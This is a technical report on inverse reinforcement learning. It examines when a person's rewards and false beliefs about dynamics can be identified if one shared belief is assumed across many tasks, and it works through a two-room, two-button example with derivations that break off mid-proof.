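# Assuming one shared dynamics belief across a person's many tasks in inverse reinforcement learning

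## Rewards, believed dynamics, and why one task cannot separate them

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, which is a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Often nobody can write the reward down, and the closest available substitute is a record of competent behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) mentions economists who watch workers choose between job offers and engineers who watch expert drivers in traffic. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) brought the problem into machine learning.

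People choose actions based on what they think those actions will do, and they can be wrong. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, give the examples of a tennis player who hits the ball into the net and a driver who skids on ice. They also cite an older psychological study in which people's judgements about projectiles were closer to Aristotelian physics than to Newton's. An observer who ignores such errors will mistake them for preferences. One remedy is to watch the same person in several tasks with different goals and assume that a single belief about how the world works, true or false, guides their behaviour in all of them. This shared-belief assumption is useful because different combinations of rewards and beliefs can explain the same behaviour in a single task.

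### The model of a person acting

The standard model of a person moving a cart between two rooms with two buttons is a Markov decision process. It has a set S of states (here, the room the cart is in) and a set A of actions (the buttons). Each action a has a transition table P_a, whose entry P_a(s'|s) is the probability that taking a in state s leads to state s'. The process is called Markov because the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A discount γ, at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay. The person's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that they take action a in state s, and the value function V(s) is the total discounted reward they expect from state s onward.

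A *task* is one reward function that a person pursues in a fixed set of states and actions. "Keep the cart in room 1" is a task that gives a reward for every step the cart spends in room 1, whichever button the person presses. "Keep the cart in room 2" is another task with the same rooms and buttons.

The textbook definition has one transition table, but here we need to distinguish two. The *real dynamics* are the probabilities with which the buttons actually move the cart. The *believed dynamics* are the probabilities the person plans with. From here on, P_a is the believed table and P_a^real is the real one.

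### Soft-optimal choice

A flawless planner presses the best button every time, and a record of flawless choices carries almost no information about how much better that button is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the extreme case: a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any record at all. Most work in the field therefore assumes some randomness in choice, with more of it where the options are close. Define the soft Q-value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the person thinks the action leads:

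Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ (P_a V)(s), where (P_a V)(s) = Σ_s' P_a(s'|s) V(s').

The person takes each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a). For the value function, put

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a),

with the natural logarithm. Together these two lines are the soft Bellman equation. The log of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum: as Kang notes, it lies between the largest Q-value and that value plus log |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. Since exp V(s) is exactly the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one, π(a|s) equals exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), and taking logarithms gives

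log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ (P_a V)(s) − V(s).

An observer can measure the left side. The right side contains the reward, the belief P_a, and the value function. Kang proves that the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution, so the reward and the belief determine the value function and therefore the whole policy. The right side measures how good an action looks to the person compared with their overall prospects in that state.

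In machine learning, the choice rule goes back to *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010). It can be read as the behaviour of someone who earns a bonus for keeping their choices random. That bonus enters V, so even when every reward is zero, the person with two buttons has a value of log 2/(1 − γ) in each room. Econometricians derived the same rule by assuming that people respond to temporary tastes that the observer cannot see. Kang shows that the two accounts predict identical behaviour when their scales match, so the record of a person's choices cannot distinguish them.

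The formula also fixes the amount of randomness at one unit. This loses little generality because, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a person who is noisier than the analyst assumes behaves like a person with proportionally smaller rewards. The paper's framework excludes fully deterministic people, because inferring the reward requires noise.

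### One press, two stories

Button 1 actually sends the cart to room 1 and button 2 sends it to room 2, wherever the cart is. The person presses button 1. They may want the cart in room 1, or they may want it in room 2 and have the buttons mixed up.

Watching for longer does not help. The second story is the first with the room names swapped in both the wish and the belief. In both stories, each button does the same thing from either room, so the person's tendency to press button 1 does not depend on where the cart is. Soft-optimal choice then yields the same frequency of button 1 in each room under both stories. But a helper who takes over the controls has to press button 1 if the first story is true and button 2 if the second is.

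The example needs a person who cannot see the rooms or does not learn, because anyone else who confused two buttons would find out after a press or two. Reddy and colleagues assume that the person's beliefs stay fixed, and they defend this for robot operators who have had some practice and still find the controls unintuitive. Errors like theirs, such as misjudging how fast a vehicle responds, last longer than a mix-up of two buttons, but the difficulty for the observer is the same.

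### Identifiability

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited, noise-free observation of behaviour determines it uniquely. "Noise-free" refers to the observer's knowledge and not to the person's choices, which stay random: the observer knows π(a|s) exactly for every state and action. If two combinations of reward and belief lead to the same π, no quantity of data can tell them apart, and whatever differs between them is not identifiable. In the two rooms, that includes what the person wants. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the matter as a question about inverting a function. Discount, reward and beliefs go in, a policy comes out, and without further restrictions one cannot get back. (They count the discount among the unknowns; it is common to treat it as known, and the argument here does so.)

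In the two rooms, the observer learns two numbers, the frequency of button 1 in each room, but has eight unknowns to infer. Four are the rewards for each pairing of room and button, and four are the believed probabilities of ending in room 1 after each pairing. In general, a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, while the reward has |S||A| and the believed dynamics have |S||A|(|S| − 1).

Even if the analyst is given the correct belief, the reward still has one free number per state. Cao and colleagues prove this by solving the displayed equation for r. For any value function, there is exactly one reward under which the observed policy is soft-optimal and has that value function. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues (2022) also find |S| degrees of freedom for one observed expert.

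Now suppose instead that the analyst knows the reward, for example that the person has to keep the cart in room 2, and wants to learn the person's belief about the dynamics. If the person favours button 1, they think it is the better way to get the cart to room 2. They might think that both buttons nearly always work, with button 1 slightly more reliable, or that both nearly always fail, with button 1 failing slightly less often. Reddy and colleagues warn of a more extreme failure, in which the fitted belief is that every action leads to the best state of the one task. If the reward depends only on the destination, exact action frequencies would rule out that belief, because it predicts that the person presses both buttons equally often, but they would not distinguish between the first two beliefs.

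When both the reward and the believed dynamics are unknown, the problem is harder than when only one is unknown, because for any belief some reward reproduces the behaviour exactly. The next section gives the proof.

### Potential shaping

When the belief is known, the rewards that remain in play form a family with a simple description. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and change the reward to

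r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ (P_a Φ)(s).

In state s the person now receives an extra Φ(s) and loses the expected discounted potential of the next state. When they arrive there, they receive that state's potential, which cancels the loss. Over a long run, everything cancels except the first potential they receive, which no choice of button can affect. In the equations, the value function becomes V + Φ, and every Φ drops out of the formula for log π. This kind of reward change, which leaves the policy unchanged, is called *potential shaping* and comes from Ng and colleagues (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Cao and colleagues, and before them the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, showed that for given dynamics and a given discount, two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy always differ only by potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*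 (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results of this type beyond finite sets of states and actions.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies how this remaining ambiguity affects different uses of a learned reward. The ambiguity does no harm if an analyst only wants to predict what the person will do next in the same rooms with the same beliefs, since every reward in the family gives the same prediction. It becomes a problem when someone plans with the reward under other dynamics, as a helper does when trying to get the person what they want in the real world.

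The reason is that the cancellation depends on P_a, the table in the person's head. Adding and subtracting the corresponding term for the real table gives

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + [Φ(s) − γ (P_a^real Φ)(s)] + γ ((P_a^real − P_a) Φ)(s).

The part in square brackets is potential shaping under the real dynamics, so it doesn't affect the choices of a helper who plans with them. The last part is a real change of reward, and it can favour one action over another wherever the belief is false. If the person has the two buttons confused, it adds γ(Φ(room 1) − Φ(room 2)) to button 1 and subtracts the same amount from button 2. The helper then presses button 2 if the potential is much higher in room 2, and button 1 if it is much higher in room 1. All these rewards explain the person's behaviour equally well.

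The dependence on beliefs comes from writing the reward as r(s,a), which already averages over possible next states. Ng and colleagues instead let the reward depend on the state the system actually reaches. Shaping then preserves the optimal policy whatever the dynamics, as Cao and colleagues remark, because the shaping term depends on where the cart actually goes. An analyst may also be willing to assume that the person cares only about rooms, not about particular buttons. If the person believes that each button leads reliably to its own room, this assumption rules out every potential except a constant, so a known belief would determine the reward up to a constant. The assumption does not separate the two stories, since the person cares only about rooms in both.

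A small error in the believed dynamics is not necessarily harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a wide range of behavioural models are too ambiguous to guarantee safe transfer of the learned reward to new dynamics, however slight the difference. The last term above makes this plausible, because it multiplies the gap between the tables, which may be tiny, by a potential that can be arbitrarily large. These are worst-case results, so the risk is smaller for an analyst who has grounds for ruling out huge potentials.

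Standard methods set the believed dynamics equal to the real ones, an assumption economists call rational expectations, and fit the reward on that basis. When the person is wrong about the dynamics, the analyst mistakes the error for a preference. In the two-room example, the analyst sees the person press button 1 and concludes that the person wants room 1.

Reddy and colleagues say that such algorithms learn incorrect rewards from people with false beliefs, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves more generally that nearly all the usual behavioural models are sensitive to a wrong transition table. More data of the usual kind cannot fix this, because counting where the cart went after each button press only improves the estimate of the real dynamics. The only evidence of what the person expected is which button they chose.

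## The shared-belief assumption stated exactly

When the person in the two rooms pursues N tasks, the observer sees N policies π_1, …, π_N. The shared-belief assumption is that one table P_a for each action makes all of these policies soft-optimal, each for its own reward:

log π_i(a|s) = r_i(s,a) + γ (P_a V_i)(s) − V_i(s), for every task i, state s and action a.

The policy, the reward and the value function carry a task index. The table and the discount carry none, and the randomness has the same scale of one unit throughout. Apart from the soft-optimal choice rule itself, this comes to five premises:

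1. Every task has the same states and the same actions.
2. The person plans with the same table P_a in every task.
3. The person learns nothing about the dynamics during a task or between tasks.
4. The discount and the amount of choice noise stay the same.
5. The tasks differ in their rewards and in nothing else that affects choice.

Reddy and colleagues use this structure in their method, fitting a separate soft Q-function for each task and one dynamics model for all of them. The equation leaves out the real dynamics because choices depend only on what the person expects. The real dynamics can therefore change from task to task without breaking the assumption. For example, if someone drives from dry asphalt onto black ice, their belief stays the same and the assumption holds until they notice the ice.

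### Hard cases

A driver might commute on weekdays and race on a circuit at weekends. The race reaches speeds that the commute never does, so the two tasks seem to have different states. The analyst can use one set of states for both tasks, containing every state that occurs in either. Some rows of P_a, such as those for cornering at 200 km/h or creeping forward in a queue, then have evidence from only one task. Pooling the tasks helps only with the rows that both use.

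The driver may also fit race tyres and know that they grip better. The driver then has two beliefs about braking, which the analyst can combine into a single table by adding the tyres to the description of the state. But this method can combine any set of beliefs. If the state includes the name of the task and every transition preserves that name, N unrelated beliefs become one table with N separate blocks. No row applies to two tasks, so the assumption is true but useless. It constrains the beliefs only if the analyst commits to a description of the states in which the tasks overlap.

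A player who improves with practice violates the premise about learning. Suppose the player starts with the two buttons mixed up and learns the truth before the second task. In the first task they want the cart in room 1 and favour button 2. In the second they want it in room 2 and favour button 2 again, this time correctly. An analyst knows both rewards, which are of equal size, has equally many observations of each task, and assumes that a button does the same thing from either room. The first task's data support "button 2 leads to room 1" as strongly as the second's support the opposite, so the best-fitting single table gives the two buttons identical effects, which the player never believed. Under such a table, a later preference for one button does not reveal which room the player wants.

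The racing driver can also violate the premise about discounts. A race ends within the hour, so the driver wears out the tyres in a way that a commuter would not. If the discount is 0.99 on the commute and 0.95 in the race, an analyst who assumes 0.99 throughout will wrongly infer that the driver's belief has changed, because γ and P_a enter the equation only as a product. The driver will appear to expect, at every step of the race, about a 4 percent chance that all future reward is lost.

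A change in choice noise is less harmful because it is equivalent to rescaling the reward. If the driver concentrates harder in the race and the reward is unknown, the inferred reward is scaled by a constant factor and P_a stays the same. If the analyst treats the reward as known, its values are wrong by that factor, and the fitted belief shifts to compensate.

The last premise is the vaguest. The driver might plan the race corner by corner but drive to work out of habit, with the same beliefs about the car in both. Soft-optimal planning then describes the race but not the commute, and an analyst who applies it to both will mistake habit for a preference or a belief.

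### One reward under several dynamics

Other work also pools evidence, but it holds something else fixed. The nearest relative reverses the roles and observes one reward under several known dynamics. Let T¹_a and T²_a be the tables of two environments, and suppose that the person knows both, has the same reward in each, and uses the same discount. Writing the reward equation for each environment and subtracting gives

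log π¹(a|s) − log π²(a|s) = γ (T¹_a V¹)(s) − V¹(s) − γ (T²_a V²)(s) + V²(s).

Eliminating the reward leaves |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns, the entries of the two value functions. The equations still hold if the same constant is added to both value functions, so the analyst can at best determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove that the analyst can do this when the two environments differ enough that the equations leave no other freedom. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues give a version of this condition that an analyst can check. For each action a, the analyst places the matrices I − γT¹_a and I − γT²_a side by side, where I is the identity matrix, then stacks these pairs over all actions. The behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix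 has rank 2|S| − 1.

In the two rooms, swapping the buttons and telling the person is enough to distinguish two motives. Someone who wants the cart in room 1 switches from button 1 to button 2, while someone who enjoys pressing button 1 does not. Two different discounts in the same environment can also distinguish these motives, if the actions differ enough in where they lead.

Some rewards cannot be identified from behaviour in any number of environments. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, one that depends only on its own past, such as the weather in a model of driving. A driver's liking for sunshine raises the reward of every manoeuvre equally, so it doesn't affect how they drive.

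*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method in which the learner chooses the dynamics in which the expert demonstrates. The learner first cycles through the available dynamics to get a usable estimate, then picks the one expected to give the most new information. After n rounds, the worst-case loss from planning with the learned reward falls roughly as 1/n, regardless of the number of available dynamics. In the experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. The guarantee assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the expert plans optimally under each dynamics. If the expert plans suboptimally, the bound grows by an amount proportional to the suboptimality.

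All these theorems assume that the person's beliefs match the environment. If the person instead holds the same false belief in both environments, their policy is the same in both, and the left side of the subtracted equation is zero. If the rank condition holds, only constant value functions solve the equation, and the inferred reward is log π plus a constant. The analyst then concludes that the person likes pressing certain buttons for its own sake.

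*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) holds only part of the reward fixed across tasks. A person has the same unknown preferences θ in every task, such as courtesy towards pedestrians, and each task adds a known reward R for its own goal, such as parking. All tasks share the same states, actions and discount, and the dynamics may vary but are known. When the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. In each state of these tasks, one action stays put and another leads to a reference state with zero reward. The person stays only if θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero and leaves only if it is at most zero. The learner adjusts R(s) to halve the range of possible values for θ(s) each time, so the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision.

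The search works only if the person knows which action is which. If they confuse the two, every answer is reversed. For example, if the true θ(s) is 0.3 and the permitted range is −1 to 1, the learner concludes that θ(s) is at most 0, then at most −0.5, then at most −0.75, and converges to −1 without encountering a contradiction.

### Planners, features and populations

A second alternative is to share the whole planning procedure. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as any function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's rationality and biases. Soft-optimal choice under a fixed table P_a is one such function. Sharing a planner therefore assumes less than sharing a belief, since the common planner could include forgetfulness or short-sightedness that no transition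 table can express. However, it also allows many more explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one attempt to learn a planner from behaviour, which starts from noisy rationality and adapts.

Tasks can also share reward features, a fixed list of properties that each task's reward adds up with its own weights. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, saw workers on an onion-processing line alternate between picking up an onion to inspect it and only rolling the onions to expose more of the surface, which is faster but less accurate. The model treats these techniques as two tasks with the same states, actions, transitions and features but different weights. The learner has to infer how many tasks there are and which demonstration belongs to which. This formally satisfies all five premises, but the transition function is given, so the model can't represent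 a worker who misjudges what rolling an onion does. The features constrain the rewards, and the method uses the tasks to learn the weights.

Different people can also share one belief. The standard likelihood in Rawat and Rust pools the trajectories of many individuals under one reward function and one transition table. If everybody has the same reward and the same belief, everybody has the same policy, and data from more people only makes the estimate of that policy more precise. If people share a belief but have different rewards, the algebra is the same as for one person doing many tasks, with a person in place of each task. The shared-belief assumption needs a different justification, though, because two people have had different practice.

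### Every belief fits every record

If all five premises hold and the analyst knows nothing about the rewards, sharing the belief does not help, no matter how many tasks there are.

Take any table P_a and any policies π_1, …, π_N that give every action some positive probability. For each task choose any function V_i on the states, and define

r_i(s,a) = log π_i(a|s) + V_i(s) − γ (P_a V_i)(s).

Under this reward the policy π_i is soft-optimal, with value function V_i, for a person who believes P_a. To check this, compute the soft Q-value that V_i would produce:

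Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + γ (P_a V_i)(s) = log π_i(a|s) + V_i(s).

Summing exp Q_i(s,a) over the actions gives exp V_i(s), because the probabilities π_i(a|s) sum to one. Its logarithm is V_i(s), as the soft Bellman equation requires. That equation has only one solution, so V_i is the value function. The probability of each action is therefore exp(Q_i(s,a) − V_i(s)), which equals π_i(a|s).

Cao and colleagues prove this formula for a person who knows the environment. Their argument uses only the facts that γ is below one and that each row of P_a is a probability distribution, so it also holds when P_a is not the real table. Since the argument works for each task separately with the same P_a, any belief fits any collection of N policies, given a suitable set of rewards.

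The simplest case is V_i = 0, where the term with P_a vanishes and the reward is log π_i(a|s). If the person presses button 1 with probability 0.8 and button 2 with probability 0.2, the rewards are −0.22 and −1.61. Under these rewards, the person cares only about which button they press and doesn't care where the cart goes, so their beliefs about the buttons make no difference. Rawat and Rust use the same formula to warn that a reward can fit behaviour perfectly and still be wrong, because log π mixes the immediate reward with the person's expectations of the future. According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly assume that the demonstrator considers only the present step, which corresponds to a constant value function.

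A perfect fit under the real dynamics is not evidence that the person has true beliefs, since any dynamics would have allowed a perfect fit. No record of behaviour can be evidence against the shared-belief assumption either, because a single table can always fit the behaviour.

Counting unknowns and observations leads to the same conclusion. Each new task brings its own policy and its own reward but no new belief, so it adds |S| more unknowns than observations. In the two rooms, the shortfall is 6 numbers with one task. With ten tasks there are 20 observations and 44 unknowns, and the missing 24 numbers are the ten value functions, with two entries each, and the four believed probabilities. Rawat and Rust make this comparison for a single policy. Their total is slightly too high, because the exact number of unknowns, including the discount, is 1 + |S|²|A|, but their conclusion stands. This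 kind of count only suggests that something will remain undetermined, while the construction above shows that the whole belief does.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a broader result of the same type, under different premises. The states are discrete, there are finitely many actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the person follows a deterministic policy. The planner may be any function from rewards to policies. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so further observation cannot help. The observer accepts any pair of planner and reward that yields the observed policy.

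Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy, because some planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward. They also cite a theorem that if a helper relies on the policy alone, then whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst loss that any behaviour could incur under any reward.

A natural reply is that such planners are contrived and that the observer should prefer simple explanations. Most of the paper answers this reply. It measures the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any acceptable pair contains the policy, since applying the planner to the reward produces it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three degenerate pairs come close to that limit, because a few short operations build them from the policy:

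- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero;
- a greedy planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the action the person takes and 0 for the others;
- an anti-greedy planner that minimises the immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

If a planner and reward form an acceptable pair, reversing the sign of both gives another acceptable pair of about the same complexity, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. The remaining step is that the realistic pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments about how intricate human biases are. The proofs also assume a programming language in which the operations they use are short.

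The greedy pair closely resembles the case V_i = 0, and the reversed pair resembles the second story in the two rooms. Seeing many tasks doesn't help the observer, because one greedy planner explains all of them once each task has a matching reward.

The two results nevertheless differ. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, so any reward can explain any behaviour. A person who chooses soft-optimally is much more constrained. If their reward is zero everywhere, they press both buttons equally often whatever they believe, so a zero reward cannot explain a preference for button 1. The free-reward construction shows instead that any belief can explain any behaviour. This result is more troubling for an analyst who hopes to learn the belief first, and it holds even though the analyst has assumed that false beliefs are the person's only irrationality.

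Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone cannot supply. They expect that a few of these, with enough data, might determine the rest. The shared-belief assumption is one of them, but the construction shows that it is not enough by itself.

### Which restrictions help

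A restriction on the rewards has to do more than make them unique for a given belief. When the dynamics are known, it is enough to know the reward of one action in every state, for example an option to quit that pays nothing. With an unknown belief it is not, and this can be shown directly. Call the action with the known reward b. Its equation reads

V_i(s) = r_i(s,b) + γ (P_b V_i)(s) − log π_i(b|s).

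For any table P_b this is a linear system with exactly one solution V_i, because γ is less than one. The formula for r_i then gives the rewards of all the other actions. So every belief still fits every record, and additional tasks still do not help. The known rewards remove |S| unknowns per task, which is just enough to stop the shortfall from growing as tasks are added, but the belief remains completely undetermined.

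Each task must therefore have fewer free reward numbers than it supplies observations. Suppose that the person in the two rooms cares only about rooms, so that r_i depends on s and not on a. Let δ(s) be the believed probability of reaching room 1 by pressing button 1 in room s, minus the same probability for button 2. Subtracting the equations for the two buttons gives

log π_i(1|s) − log π_i(2|s) = γ δ(s) (V_i(room 1) − V_i(room 2)).

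The reward has cancelled, so each task has two observations and only one unknown of its own, the difference in value between the rooms. The ratio of the left side in room 1 to the left side in room 2 is δ(1)/δ(2) in every task where the person prefers one room to the other. From this ratio, the analyst learns how the influence the person believes the buttons have differs between the rooms. The analyst can also test the shared-belief assumption, because the observed ratio could differ between two tasks.

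Even so, the analyst learns only the product of δ and each difference in value. Doubling δ and halving every difference leaves these products unchanged, as long as δ stays between −1 and 1. So does reversing the sign of both, which is the same mix-up of the buttons applied consistently to all the tasks. A person who presses button 1 in one task and button 2 in another might want room 1 and then room 2, or might have the buttons confused and want room 2 and then room 1.

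Knowing the reward in one task settles the sign, because it shows which button the person thinks leads to which room. The analyst can then use the same belief to interpret the person's behavior in the other tasks. Rawat and Rust describe a study that uses a known reward like this. Its subjects are professional tennis servers, who presumably want to win the game, and it tries to recover their beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. It also needs restrictions on the form of those beliefs. Reddy and colleagues likewise train their model on tasks with known rewards. They note that it could in principle learn from tasks with unknown rewards, but that in practice this usually makes the correct belief too difficult to find. If the rewards are completely unrestricted, no amount of data can remove the difficulty.

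## How many tasks with known rewards identify the belief

An analyst who sets the tasks, or who watches a game with fixed scoring rules, knows the rewards in advance, so the person's choices reveal something about what they believe. Suppose the analyst also knows the person's policy for each task exactly. With |S| states, |S| − 1 sufficiently different tasks then determine the whole belief, provided the analyst knows what the person believes about one of the actions. Without that knowledge, no number of tasks is enough if the person believes every transition is possible. The derivation below is original to this report and uses only the soft Bellman equation and linear algebra.

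### What known rewards leave open

Write r_i,a for the column of rewards that action a earns in task i, with one entry per state, and log π_i,a for the column of log-frequencies of that action. The equation for soft-optimal choice then becomes

(I − γP_a) V_i = r_i,a − log π_i,a, for every task i and action a,

where I is the identity matrix. The analyst knows the right side; call it c_i,a. The left side is a product of two unknowns, the believed table and the value function. A change in one can therefore compensate for a change in the other.

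To see which changes do, take any matrix M that has an inverse and whose rows each sum to one, with one row and one column per state. Define a new table for every action by

P'_a = [I − (I − γP_a) M⁻¹] / γ.

This is the same as I − γP'_a = (I − γP_a) M⁻¹. If V'_i = M V_i, then M⁻¹ and M cancel in the product, and

(I − γP'_a) V'_i = (I − γP_a) V_i = c_i,a.

So P'_a and V'_i satisfy the equation with the same rewards and choice frequencies. Since the frequencies in each state sum to one, V'_i also solves the soft Bellman equation for a person who believes P'_a. That equation has only one solution, so V'_i is that person's value function, and they choose each action with the same frequency as the original person.

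P'_a must also be a probability table. Its rows sum to one automatically, because M⁻¹ leaves constant functions unchanged, but its entries could be negative, so M must keep them nonnegative for every action. If every entry of every P_a is positive, all matrices M close enough to the identity qualify, so the belief has indistinguishable neighbours in every direction that M allows. M has |S|(|S| − 1) free numbers. Because M does not depend on the rewards, the two people agree in every task with a known reward r(s,a), including tasks that nobody has set yet.

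One of these changes is for the person to think that room 1 is five percentage points more likely after every button press, whichever button they press and wherever the cart is. The future then looks better or worse by the same amount in every situation, so their choices stay the same. Other changes alter how much the person thinks the cart's current position matters.

### The two rooms in numbers

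Let γ be 0.9, and compare two people with these beliefs:

| Believed chance of ending in room 1 | Button 1, from room 1 | Button 1, from room 2 | Button 2, from room 1 | Button 2, from room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Second person | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

The first person thinks the cart tends to stay where it is and each button nudges it. The second thinks the cart's position makes no difference and the buttons are stronger. The matrix M with rows (0.748, 0.252) and (0.108, 0.892) turns the first belief into the second.

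Now both people get a reward of 1 for every step the cart spends in room 1. For the first person, being in room 1 is worth 1.5625 more than being in room 2, because the cart will probably stay there. Choosing button 1 over button 2 raises the chance of room 1 by 0.4, so button 1 is better by 0.9 × 0.4 × 1.5625 = 0.5625. For the second person, room 1 is worth only 1 more, because the next room does not depend on the current one. But button 1 raises the chance of room 1 by 0.625, so it is again better by 0.9 × 0.625 × 1 = 0.5625. Both people press button 1 about 64 percent of the time in either room.

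The first person believes that choosing button 1 over button 2 has an effect of 0.4, but their choices are compatible with any effect from 0.14 to 0.76. Let d be the difference that already being in room 1 makes to the chance of ending there, for a given button; it is 0.4 for the first person and 0 for the second. Moving from one compatible belief to another multiplies the effect of the buttons by (1 − γd')/(1 − γd), where d' is the new difference. Both brackets are positive because γ is below one, so the effect cannot become negative. Knowing the reward therefore rules out the possibility that the person has the buttons mixed up, but it does not determine how strong they think the buttons' effect is.

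### Why |S| − 1 tasks exhaust the evidence

No task rules out any table in the family P'_a, but a small number of tasks can rule out all other tables. Suppose every function on the states can be written as a weighted sum of the observed tasks' value functions and the constant function. This requires at least |S| − 1 tasks.

Let P'_a be some other table that fits all these tasks, with value functions V'_i. Define M as the linear map that sends each V_i to V'_i and leaves constant functions alone. The matrices (I − γP'_a)M and I − γP_a then give the same result, c_i,a, when applied to V_i. They also agree on the constant function, which both multiply by 1 − γ. Two matrices that agree on a spanning set are equal, so

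(I − γP'_a) M = I − γP_a.

Because γ is below one, I − γP_a and I − γP'_a are invertible, and so is M. The new table has the form defined above. Further tasks cannot narrow the family, because all its members predict the same choices in them. After seeing |S| − 1 suitable tasks, an analyst can predict the person's behaviour in any later task with a known reward, but may still be wrong about what the person believes.

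Counting frequencies and unknowns gives the same result. Each task supplies |S|(|A| − 1) free frequencies, so |S| − 1 tasks supply |S|(|S| − 1)(|A| − 1). The belief contains |S|(|S| − 1)|A| unknown numbers, which exceeds this by |S|(|S| − 1), the size of M.

The analyst can check the spanning condition without knowing the belief. For any one action a, the columns c_i,a and the constant function span the space of functions on the states exactly when the value functions and the constant function do, because I − γP_a is invertible and maps constants to constants. Ordinary goals usually meet this condition. For example, suppose each task gives a small reward w for every step in one particular state, with one task for each state except the last. For small w, the value function of task k is close to a constant plus w times column k of (I − γP̄)⁻¹, where P̄ is the average of the believed tables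 over the actions. The |S| columns of this matrix are independent and add up to a constant, so any |S| − 1 of them span the space together with the constant function.

A bonus for pressing button 1, given wherever the cart is, fails the check. It makes both rooms equally valuable, so the person has no reason to think about where the cart will go.

### Anchor actions

An *anchor action* is an action whose believed consequences the analyst knows in every state. (Rawat and Rust use the same term for an action with a known reward, which is a different thing.) If b is an anchor action, any candidate table must have P'_b = P_b, so

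(I − γP_b) M⁻¹ = I − γP_b.

Multiplying by the inverse of I − γP_b gives M = I, so only one belief remains in the family, and |S| − 1 tasks identify it.

The argument also gives a way to compute the belief. The anchor's equation yields each value function, V_i = (I − γP_b)⁻¹ c_i,b. For every other action a, the analyst then knows P_aV_i = (V_i − c_i,a)/γ. Each row of P_a is a probability distribution over next states, and each task gives the average of V_i under that distribution. Since the probabilities sum to one, |S| − 1 such averages determine the row. Fewer tasks are not enough to determine a row whose entries are all positive.

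In the two rooms, one task is enough. Suppose the analyst knows that the person believes (0.5, 0.1) about button 2, and sees them press button 1 with log-odds of 0.5625 in both rooms when room 1 pays 1 per step. Button 2 is equally frequent in both rooms, so subtracting its two equations shows that the difference in value between the rooms, multiplied by 1 − 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.64, equals the difference in reward, 1. The difference in value is therefore 1/0.64 = 1.5625. Button 1 must then raise each believed chance by 0.5625/(0.9 × 1.5625) = 0.4 relative to button 2, which gives (0.9, 0.5).

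An analyst who wrongly took the believed chances for button 2 to be (0.175, 0.175) would get (0.8, 0.8) for button 1 by the same arithmetic. The fit would be perfect, so it would not reveal the mistake. A good anchor is therefore an action whose consequences the person can hardly misjudge, such as leaving the controls alone when the cart is standing still. Setting the belief equal to the real dynamics for a difficult action brings back the assumption the method was supposed to avoid.

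### Beliefs that identify themselves

Some beliefs can be identified without an anchor, because every M other than the identity would produce a negative probability. This is true of deterministic beliefs, in which each action leads to one definite next state, if the person also believes that from every state they can avoid any given state forever. Avoiding the current state means leaving it and never coming back.

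Write K for M⁻¹ and K(s,t) for its entries, and let s_a be the state to which the person thinks action a leads from s. The entries of P'_a are non-negative only if

K(s,t) ≤ γ K(s_a,t) whenever s ≠ t, and K(t,t) ≤ 1 + γ K(t_a,t).

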